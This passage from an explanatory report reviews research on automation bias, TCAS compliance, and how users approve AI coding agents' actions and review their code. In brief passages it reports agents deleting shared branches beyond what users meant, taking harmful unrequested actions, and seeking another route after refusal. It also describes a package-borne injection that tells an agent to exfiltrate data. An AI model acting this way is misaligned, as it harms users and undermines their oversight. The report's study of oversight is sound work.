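Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 followed the final false diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Manzey and colleagues had expected a longer run of good advice to make people more careless, but among students with no earlier failure the result went slightly the other way. Perhaps the longer session gave them more practice at reading the system. The researchers also acknowledge that two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop. In real workplaces it usually takes months or years.

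Students who saw the aid fail once at the start rated it as less trustworthy, and their trust recovered only slowly as correct diagnoses followed. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. Throughout the session they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. Surveys of operators' trust in an AI system might therefore reveal little about how carefully they check it. The result is also the basis for training operators with deliberately false diagnoses.

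Manzey and colleagues explain these results with two feedback loops. In the first, each time advice proves correct, the operator trusts it more and may check it a little less. If nothing bad happens, she has saved effort without consequence, so she checks even less. In the second, a failure makes her trust the aid less and check it more, and this effect is much stronger. The second loop operates less often when the aid is more reliable.

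This fits the broader account in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which treats complacency and most automation bias as problems of attention. They argue that an automated aid leads people to direct their attention elsewhere, and that how much they do so depends on the person, the situation and the automation. An operator may skip a reading, or she may open it out of habit while thinking about something else. Ten of the eleven errors in the second experiment fit one of these descriptions.

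If attention is the problem, telling operators to be careful will not be enough. In all three experiments, the researchers had told participants that the aid could fail and that they should check it. Most did check, at least partly, but they did not reliably notice the one case in which its advice was wrong.

The share of people who followed a first false diagnosis was 74% in 2008, and 43% and 20% in the two experiments reported in 2012. Differences in training, faults and simulation version could all have contributed, but no experiment isolated their effects. Acceptance rates would have hidden most of this variation. Assuming again that people accepted every correct diagnosis, the rate was 98% in 2008, 97% in the first 2012 experiment, and 96% in the second among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses and no earlier failure. The catch rates for the same groups were 26%, 57% and 86%.

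### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

AutoCAMS is a simplified task with a simple aid. Researchers in Turin and Dublin have tested an aid closer to current products, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 47 participants, all chemical engineering graduate students. Everyone had alarms and on-screen procedures. One group also had an AI system that predicted failures, named the likely cause and recommended a short series of actions.

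In one scenario, a tank's automatic pressure control fails. The AI system recommends switching to manual control and gives an exact value for the flow of nitrogen into the tank. The participant acknowledges the suggestion and makes the change by hand, so the AI system is advisory-only.

On average, the group with AI advice reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster and followed the correct procedure more accurately. They also had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. The eventual outcomes for the plant, such as whether it shut down or overheated, were nearly the same in both groups.

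Their awareness of the situation was lower, however, according to questionnaires about how well they understood the plant's current state and what would happen next. (The paper's abstract says awareness increased, but the scores in its results fell.) Eye-tracking showed that during critical alarms the participants with AI advice concentrated on the suggestion box rather than the procedures, and they opened fewer displays of the plant itself. This leaves an operator with less information for recognising wrong advice, though it would be efficient if the advice were always right.

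The trial cannot show whether participants would have recognised wrong advice, because it contained no deliberately wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI system's recommended values as optimal and counted any departure from them as the participant's error, so a participant who rejected a suggestion for a good reason would have received a worse score. People who departed further from the recommended values also took longer to restore the plant, but this would be expected when the advice is good, and it does not show how departures would affect recovery when the advice is bad.

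Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier trial of decision support for nuclear plants, in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster with the system than without it. Such results make a good case for giving operators AI advice, but they are not evidence that operators can check that advice effectively.

### Would experienced operators do better?

Every participant in the AutoCAMS experiments and the formaldehyde trial was a student. An operator with twenty years on one unit knows much better how it should behave, and she may notice that a recommendation is odd before she checks any trends. She also knows the people who would be hurt if something went wrong. Students in the 2008 experiment received €40 for completing the study, and their mistakes in the simulation could not hurt anyone.

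Mistakes in AutoCAMS were also easy to correct. A student who ordered the wrong repair could see within about a minute that the fault had not cleared, and could then try another. Participants could therefore test the aid's suggestion by carrying it out, and some may have been less careful than they would have been with an irreversible action.

Research with people who have relevant training gives some reason for optimism. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its quality.

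The cadets had received both military training and some education in AI, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that this background explains the difference. The comparison also doesn't show how experts behave, because the cadets were students themselves. The survey took about 12 minutes, whereas an operator who has worked with the same system every night for a year has to stay attentive under different conditions.

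Studies disagree on whether professionals show automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 evaluations of AI systems that help people analyse data and make decisions, in fields such as medicine and teaching rather than control rooms. Among studies in which the AI suggested one option and a person decided, some found that experts showed automation bias and others found that they did not. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many such contradictions arise because researchers describe their tasks poorly and do too little testing with intended users. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

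Expertise probably helps most with errors that knowledge can reveal, such as a recommendation that makes no sense for the unit. It is less clear that expertise helps someone who opens the right reading but does not take it in. The students who did this had shown in training that they could interpret the readings, and an expert's checks may be even more routine than theirs.

Wrong advice was also easier to catch in the experiments than it would be in a plant. The readings in AutoCAMS always unambiguously contradicted the false diagnosis, whereas a drifting sensor or a fouled heat exchanger can leave room for doubt. A check took seconds, while at the Israeli dairy it took 15 minutes and required a ladder. The wrong diagnosis also came within a few hours of an explicit warning to expect one, whereas an operator whose system is wrong once in several thousand recommendations may have heard that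 warning years ago.

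## How pilots respond to automated advice

Airline pilots have far more training than the students in the process-control experiments, but in simulators they have also followed advice that their own instruments contradicted. On real flights over Europe, however, pilots often fail to follow collision warnings that they are required to obey.

### Shutting down the wrong engine

In 1992, Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The paper's summary of the study gives no sample size, and groups as small as four pilots could produce these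 percentages, so the true gap might be much smaller or larger.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the advice without checking for contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the advice anyway. The 75% could include both kinds. When Manzey and colleagues asked their misled students what they had seen, only one in eleven fitted the description of strong bias.

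Long experience may not help pilots much. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

### Does a second person help?

An airliner has two pilots, and many control rooms have more than one operator, so a colleague might catch what one person misses. Skitka tested this idea in a study she reported to NASA, using students and a simplified flight task. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map.

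Skitka's first study measured how often people err when working alone. Half of the 80 participants had an automated aid that announced events and displayed a recommended response. Skitka told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

On average, participants with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, catching only about 35%. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. The aid still improved their overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89.

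In the second study, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair flew while the other helped monitor and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either, nor did telling participants during training that they must verify.

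One kind of training did reduce commission errors, though not omission errors. Participants who learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 after the ordinary training.

In a companion simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, two-person crews of real pilots still showed automation bias, though the study did not include pilots flying alone for comparison. Asking a second plant operator to confirm each recommendation may therefore not double the checking, especially if that operator has other work to do.

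### Describing a problem or recommending an action

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) used this problem to compare two kinds of aid. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display recommending control actions.

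Sarter and Schroeder tested two displays for pilots, one that described the problem and one that recommended actions. Both helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots who had them performed worse than pilots with no aid, and the harm was greater with the display that recommended actions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that describing the problem may be the better design unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

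One possible reason is that a pilot who reads "tailplane ice" still has to choose a response, and while choosing she may notice that the aircraft's behavior doesn't match the diagnosis. For a furnace, the equivalent would be a message that a tube is fouling instead of an instruction to cut the fuel. The advantage may not carry over, however, because in the AutoCAMS simulation, adding recommended actions to a false diagnosis made little difference to how many students followed it.

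### An advisory that pilots must obey

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an aircraft's last protection against a mid-air collision. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that report altitude. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for it and prepare. If a collision still seems possible, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". The resolution advisory usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest.

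Pilots should start to respond to a collision avoidance system's resolution advisory within five seconds, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020), by IATA (the airlines' trade association) and EUROCONTROL (the European organisation for air navigation safety). The guidance tells pilots to follow the advisory even when an air traffic controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. A stall, wind-shear or ground-proximity warning therefore takes priority. Even a pilot who does not follow the advisory must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to it.

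The rule is strict because each aircraft's response depends on the other's. If both have TCAS, the systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew is directed to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who follows her own judgement instead can defeat the other crew's manoeuvre, even if that crew responds correctly.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes a Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 flying towards each other at the same altitude. A controller busy with another conflict was late in telling the 737 to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued coordinated advisories to both aircraft, and the ATR's pilot obeyed an instruction to descend. If the 737's pilot had followed the controller's instruction, both aircraft would have been descending.

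In July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev's crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend, despite an advisory to climb from their collision-avoidance system (TCAS). The Boeing's crew were following their own TCAS advisory to descend.

IATA and EUROCONTROL estimate that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about five. They acknowledge that it can't resolve every conflict and can occasionally create one. The case for always following its advice is that pilots have only seconds to act and cannot know what the other crew will do.

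### Why the radar study has two sets of results

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used radar data to check whether pilots followed TCAS resolution advisories. The data covered 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. Aircraft transmit a message to the ground when TCAS issues a resolution advisory, so the researchers could compare each instruction with the aircraft's later movement. They excluded advisories that lasted less than eight seconds or whose messages lacked the necessary detail, which left 1,032 first advisories to assess.

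The first method, Method A, checked the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. Pilots who receive a "climb" advisory should reach at least 1,500 feet per minute. To allow a margin for error, Method A counted the advisory as followed if the aircraft was climbing at between about 1,200 and 2,200 feet per minute. It classed a slower climb as not followed, a descent as opposite, and a faster climb as excessive. By this standard, pilots followed 38% of advisories and flew in the opposite direction on 34%.

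The 34% figure is misleading. About nine in ten of the "opposite" cases were "level off" advisories, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude. For example, if an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, close to the average for these cases, the pilot may take the permitted five seconds to react and then slow the climb at the recommended rate for three seconds. At the eight-second check, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Method A classes any climb above 500 feet per minute as opposite, even though the pilot has met the standard.

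After experts raised this kind of objection, the researchers added Method B, which accounts for the aircraft's initial speed, the five-second reaction time and a realistic rate of change. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. It also separates pilots who responded too weakly from those who made no measurable change.

| Response | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
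|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | not separated | not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The 12-second columns cover only advisories that were still active at that point. Michalski and Drozdowski don't say which method is better and propose settling the question with data recorded on board. But Method B seems closer to what most people would mean by disobeying an instruction, and its results suggest that real opposite responses are rare.

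Even under Method B, pilots followed only about a third of "climb" and "descend" advisories at eight seconds. These advisories require the clearest change of course. In 63 of 270 cases (23%), there was no measurable response. Among aircraft that had been flying level, there was no measurable response in 24 of 38 cases.

The researchers examined close encounters, in which two aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. When pilots followed a "climb" advisory, the average vertical gap was 625 feet, compared with 297 feet when they did not respond. In one encounter where the pilot did not respond, the gap was 24 feet. Only two pilots in this comparison had followed a "climb" advisory, so the averages are a rough guide. Following "level off" advisories showed no clear benefit.

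### Why pilots hold back

The radar study did not investigate pilots' reasons, but the large number of "level off" advisories suggests one. TCAS does not account for the altitudes assigned by controllers, so when two aircraft are heading quickly for levels 1,000 feet apart, it may predict a collision even though both pilots intend to stop in time. A pilot who knows her assigned altitude may see little reason to level off early. She has information that the system lacks, which is the usual argument for leaving a person in charge, but she can't be sure that the other crew will stop at their assigned altitude.

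Pilots may also ignore an advisory because they can see the other aircraft and think they can avoid it. The pilots' association IFALPA warns, according to FlightGlobal, that the aircraft they see may not be the one on the TCAS display. Seeing the other aircraft is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because pilots also ignored advisories at high altitude, where they are less likely to see it in time.

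Pilots get little practice with real advisories. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) used an earlier count to calculate that one occurred every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

Pilots' own accounts are consistent with the radar data. In a 2017 survey cited by Michalski and Drozdowski, a significant number of pilots admitted that crews often do not follow advisories. But a survey can't provide a reliable compliance rate, because a pilot might remember obeying without knowing that she climbed too slowly, and some pilots start in the wrong direction and correct themselves within seconds. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* warns that pilots' reports alone are unlikely to establish what happened in an encounter.

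### Letting the autopilot respond

When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, pilots of most aircraft must disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus offers a function that can do it automatically. It is called AP/FD TCAS, for autopilot and flight director, a display that guides the pilot's control movements. The function sets the vertical speed needed to avoid the other aircraft, and the autopilot flies at that speed. The crew monitor the autopilot and take over if it performs the manoeuvre incorrectly. IATA and EUROCONTROL say the function also reduces overreaction by pilots.

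Airbus presents the automatic response function as a remedy for poor compliance, alongside another function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace. The radar study compared aircraft families but did not separate aircraft with the automatic response from those without it, so its figures don't measure how much the function helps.

Honeywell's Ford treats a successful advisory period as evidence that software is ready to act on its own. Airbus, by contrast, argues for automation because crews too often fail to carry out the advice. Either high or low acceptance can therefore be used to argue for removing the human step. The argument from low acceptance works only if separate evidence shows that the advice is better than what people do without it.

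### What carries over to a plant

A plant manager cannot predict how people will behave from the word "advisory" or from written procedures. Pilots often fail to follow TCAS advisories, even though the rule requiring them to do so is very clear. In the engine-fire simulation, most pilots followed a checklist that was wrong.

The manager therefore has to measure acceptance, and the definition can change the result as much as it did in the radar study. Suppose the furnace system recommends raising the setpoint from 360°C to 364°C, and the operator makes the change in four steps over 20 minutes to avoid stressing the tubes. A log that checks the setpoint after five minutes would record this as an override. If the log instead counted any temperature rise as acceptance, it might include a change that the operator had already begun before the recommendation.

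Overrides also need checking for harm. Suppose a system recommends that one operator send more liquid to a storage tank and that another draw more out. If the first accepts and the second refuses, the tank may overflow, even though each recommendation looked optional on its own. When a fault develops quickly, waiting can have the same effect as refusing. Counting every override as a success for human oversight would miss these cases.

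Most plant advice differs from TCAS in ways that make it hard to justify requiring operators to follow it automatically. Operators at Port Arthur had minutes rather than seconds to act on the steam forecasts. Pilots train for a small set of standard instructions, whereas an operator may receive many kinds of recommendation, some of them unfamiliar. TCAS also has to meet international standards, and its developers revised it after studying its performance in service. A newly installed AI system fitted to one refinery's data has no comparable record. At Port Arthur, a rule that operators must always act on the coke-drum predictions could have made them act on many wrong ones.

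## Approval prompts and code review in AI-assisted programming

A programmer working with an AI coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions in a day, whereas a pilot may go years between collision advisories. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published figures on how often users approve the agent's actions, and has separately tested how often people refuse commands they should refuse.

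### How a coding agent asks for approval

A coding agent writes software and does related work, such as running tests, installing packages and deleting old files. For a long time, Claude Code by default asked for permission before running a command or modifying a file. Suppose a developer wants to know why a test keeps failing. The agent reads the code, concludes that a folder of outdated files is the cause, and proposes a one-line command to delete it. The developer sees the command and can either refuse it or allow it to run immediately.

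The agent therefore has write access, but the software stops it from acting until she agrees. This setup is closer to the confirm-and-execute aid in Manzey and colleagues' experiment than to the furnace, where the operator types 364 herself. In that experiment, people stopped wrong actions about equally often under both arrangements, so evidence from approval prompts is also relevant to strictly advisory systems.

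Users often cannot judge a command just by reading it. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them there, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. To catch the mistake, he would have to notice where the command would take effect.

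*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine whatever the script contains.

### Approving steps and rejecting plans

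In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a change in the users, the agent or the method of counting.

The 97% approval rate counts only the prompts that people still see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. If users exempt the commands they consider safe, the remaining prompts should be riskier than average, which makes the 97% rate look worse. But the people least inclined to read prompts may also have turned them off, which would make the remaining users more careful than average.

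Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One reason may be that a plan gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that abstract plans and previews of file changes contain the most information, while the usual prompt, a raw command on a single line, contains the least.

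The 39% also doesn't measure what share of faulty plans developers catch. A developer may reject a sound plan because reading it gave her a better idea, and plans may be wrong far more often than steps. A plant that gets both kinds of advice should still record them separately, because a pooled acceptance rate would mostly reflect how many of each the system issued. For example, "Raise the outlet to 364°C" is a step, while a proposal for running the furnace through tomorrow's change of crude oil is a plan.

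People who do weigh a larger decision can still adopt the option the agent favours. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with a coding agent. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. They missed no error, since both options were defensible, but a different coin flip would often have produced a different analysis, which makes this a fairly pure case of de facto control. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

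### One dangerous command per session

If dangerous commands are rare, users who approve 97% of prompts could be catching every dangerous command or none. To find out, an evaluator has to know which commands are dangerous before users see them.

Anthropic ran a large seeded test as a controlled study. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

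The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
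| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester who approved all 50 prompts, 49 harmless and one dangerous, would have an approval rate of 100%, while one who refused only the dangerous prompt would have a rate of 98%. Among real users, a two-point difference could just as easily come from the kind of work they do.

### How much weight the 13.6% can bear

The testers were not working on their own projects. Some may have assumed, correctly, that the study environment contained nothing worth protecting, which would make approving a sensible way to get on with the task. A developer whose customer database is at stake has more reason to check before approving. But people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual, so it is unclear in which direction the results are biased.

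The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the command would appear. Approval fatigue is a likely explanation, and interviews support it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described growing less careful, clicking through familiar prompts, and skipping review when they were short of time.

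Anthropic published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several of its plans, so it had an interest in humans scoring low and the classifier scoring high. The announcement gives no figure for how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier Anthropic test, in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That second sample is small, though its cases may resemble everyday errors better than a clearly dangerous command does.

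Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe and that auto mode is an improvement. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which an outside software package comes with instructions for the agent to fetch files using a second package, which secretly copies the user's data. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

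Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats and missed only 11.7% of the blatantly destructive ones. But about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew it, whereas Anthropic's testers had no such warning and met one dangerous command in a whole session.

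Players' vigilance also led to false alarms. About 45% refused a harmless command to clear a folder of temporary build files. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while refusing no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A developer who refused that many safe commands in real work would soon stop using the agent or stop checking its commands.

The command that players missed most often, at 64.7%, ran a script with the harmless name "analyze" that sent data to an outside server. The script's contents were visible in the log just above the prompt, so players could have checked them, as people using AutoCAMS could have checked the readings.

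Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose the mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more risky work, regardless of how well people review it.

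Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which matches the engineer's habit. This advice only makes sense if people examine a few important actions much more carefully than the testers examined a stream of routine ones. They plausibly do, but neither the experiment nor the comparison of flagged sessions measured this.

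*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use AI agents. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey cannot show why the groups differed. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the association between knowing of incidents and approving without close review remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people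 had used agents.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

A developer can also let the agent work without asking for approval, watch what it does, and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, from February 2026, found signs of this in records of Claude Code use. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

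A drop in refusals can therefore mean that people have moved their oversight to after acceptance. For example, a furnace operator might accept every setpoint but watch the tube temperatures for the next half-hour and reverse the change if they climb too fast. That operator would look completely passive in an acceptance log.

The increase in interruptions is modest, however, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Anthropic cautions that part of the shift towards automatic approval may simply be people setting up the product as they like it. Users who have turned off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so some of their interruptions may replace refusals.

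Most interruptions seem to be meant to correct the agent's work rather than to prevent damage. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching an agent may work well for keeping it on course but do little to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

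### Reviewing the finished code

Software teams have a second check, code review. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits that others can read, discuss, and either merge into the main version or reject. A reviewer can usually spend hours on it, and sees the complete change instead of a single command.

Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review commands carefully. Of the 105 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of what had changed, were less likely to skip close review of four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive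 commands and changes to production settings.

Reviewers accept AI-written changes somewhat less often than changes written by people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of pull requests written with an agent and 91.0% of those written by people. In both groups, over half of the merged requests were accepted without revision.

How many of them a person had examined is harder to establish. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for shared code, and found that 61% received no review. That sounds like a collapse of oversight, but it mixes very different projects. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects that had both kinds of pull request, the gap was reversed:

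| In the same projects | Written by an agent (9,616) | Written by a person (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Agent-written and human-written changes were almost equally likely to have a human reviewer, but about 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues warn against treating review counts as a measure of human oversight. The counts can understate oversight as well as overstate it, since a person may read a change closely and merge it without leaving a comment.

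Records from one company show what can happen when AI produces more work than people can check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the developers submitted 196,212 pull requests. By the end, AI had written about 90% of new pull requests, and each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

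The AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that reviews also took longer across 718 firms after they adopted coding agents. Reviews drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These findings suggest that reviewers still examined some changes closely. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, they seem to have done so while letting more of the rest through.

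Spending more time on a review may not make it more careful, though. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 software engineers, participants spent longer on code labeled "AI-written" but did not examine it more thoroughly.

Evidence is mixed on whether more defects got through. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and found little difference between merged agent-written and human-written pull requests. But in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, an automated scanner found new vulnerabilities in almost wholly agent-written code at about 3.8 times the rate in code that people wrote alone. None of these results measures the share of the AI's mistakes that reviewers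 caught. A stable number of bugs could mean that reviewers caught the mistakes, or that the AI made few and reviewers caught almost none.

The roles are reversed when an AI reviews code and a developer decides whether to act on its comments. This arrangement is closer to advisory software in a plant. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that developers at one company accepted nearly three-quarters of such comments and closed the other 26.2% without acting on them. One developer there worried that colleagues would assume the bot had already pointed out everything that was wrong. Any bug they missed for that reason would be an omission error.

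According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a controlled study found that AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention and led them to report more minor problems. The reviews did not help them find more of the serious problems or save time. A tool that ranks alarms could redirect an operator's attention in the same way, even if she never follows a wrong instruction from it.

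### From the terminal to the control room

Plants differ most obviously in how often the software prompts operators. The furnace system in the earlier example issues 200 recommendations a month, about seven a day. At that rate, an operator would need more than a week to reach the 50 prompts after which the testers' catch rate had dropped to 5%, and nobody has shown whether such fatigue builds up across days. The Israeli dairy, with about 130 alerts a day, is much closer to a coding session. A system that rarely issues recommendations could therefore cause less approval fatigue, but it would also give operators less practice at judging the advice.

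Developers can undo much of what an agent does. Project files are normally under version control, which keeps earlier copies, so Anthropic lets the agent edit them without a classifier check. Accepting changes first and checking them later is reasonable under those conditions. A plant operator can restore the old setpoint in seconds, but she cannot remove the coke that formed in the furnace tubes in the meantime or recover flared gas. However, she often has more time than a developer to notice a mistake, because a furnace takes minutes to heat up, while a deleted database is gone at once.

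A refusal may not be final in either setting. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that coding agents look for another route after a user turns down a request. Similarly, if an operator rejects a recommendation of 364°C, advisory software that recalculates after every override could recommend 363°C and then 362°C. If the operator gives in and accepts 362°C, the log will contain two overrides and an acceptance, but the temperature will still have risen.

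Operators are probably better trained for their task than developers are for theirs. They work on one unit for years and know the normal range of each setting, while a developer may have to approve an unfamiliar command in a programming language she barely reads. But the commands the testers missed were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, whereas a wrong setpoint can look exactly like a right one, and the operator can then catch it only by also checking the state of the furnace. Operators' catch rate could be well above 13.6% or below it, and only a seeded test with the plant's own operators would show which.

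## Acceptance and override rates in working plants

Published seeded tests from working plants are hard to find, and few companies have published even the share of recommendations their operators carry out. Most accounts come from firms that build or sell the software. They describe operators as "mostly" following the advice, accepting it well, or finding it too much work, and rarely give a percentage.

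### Google's cooling advice

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended more efficient ways to run the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. Two years later, software was controlling the cooling directly at several sites (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

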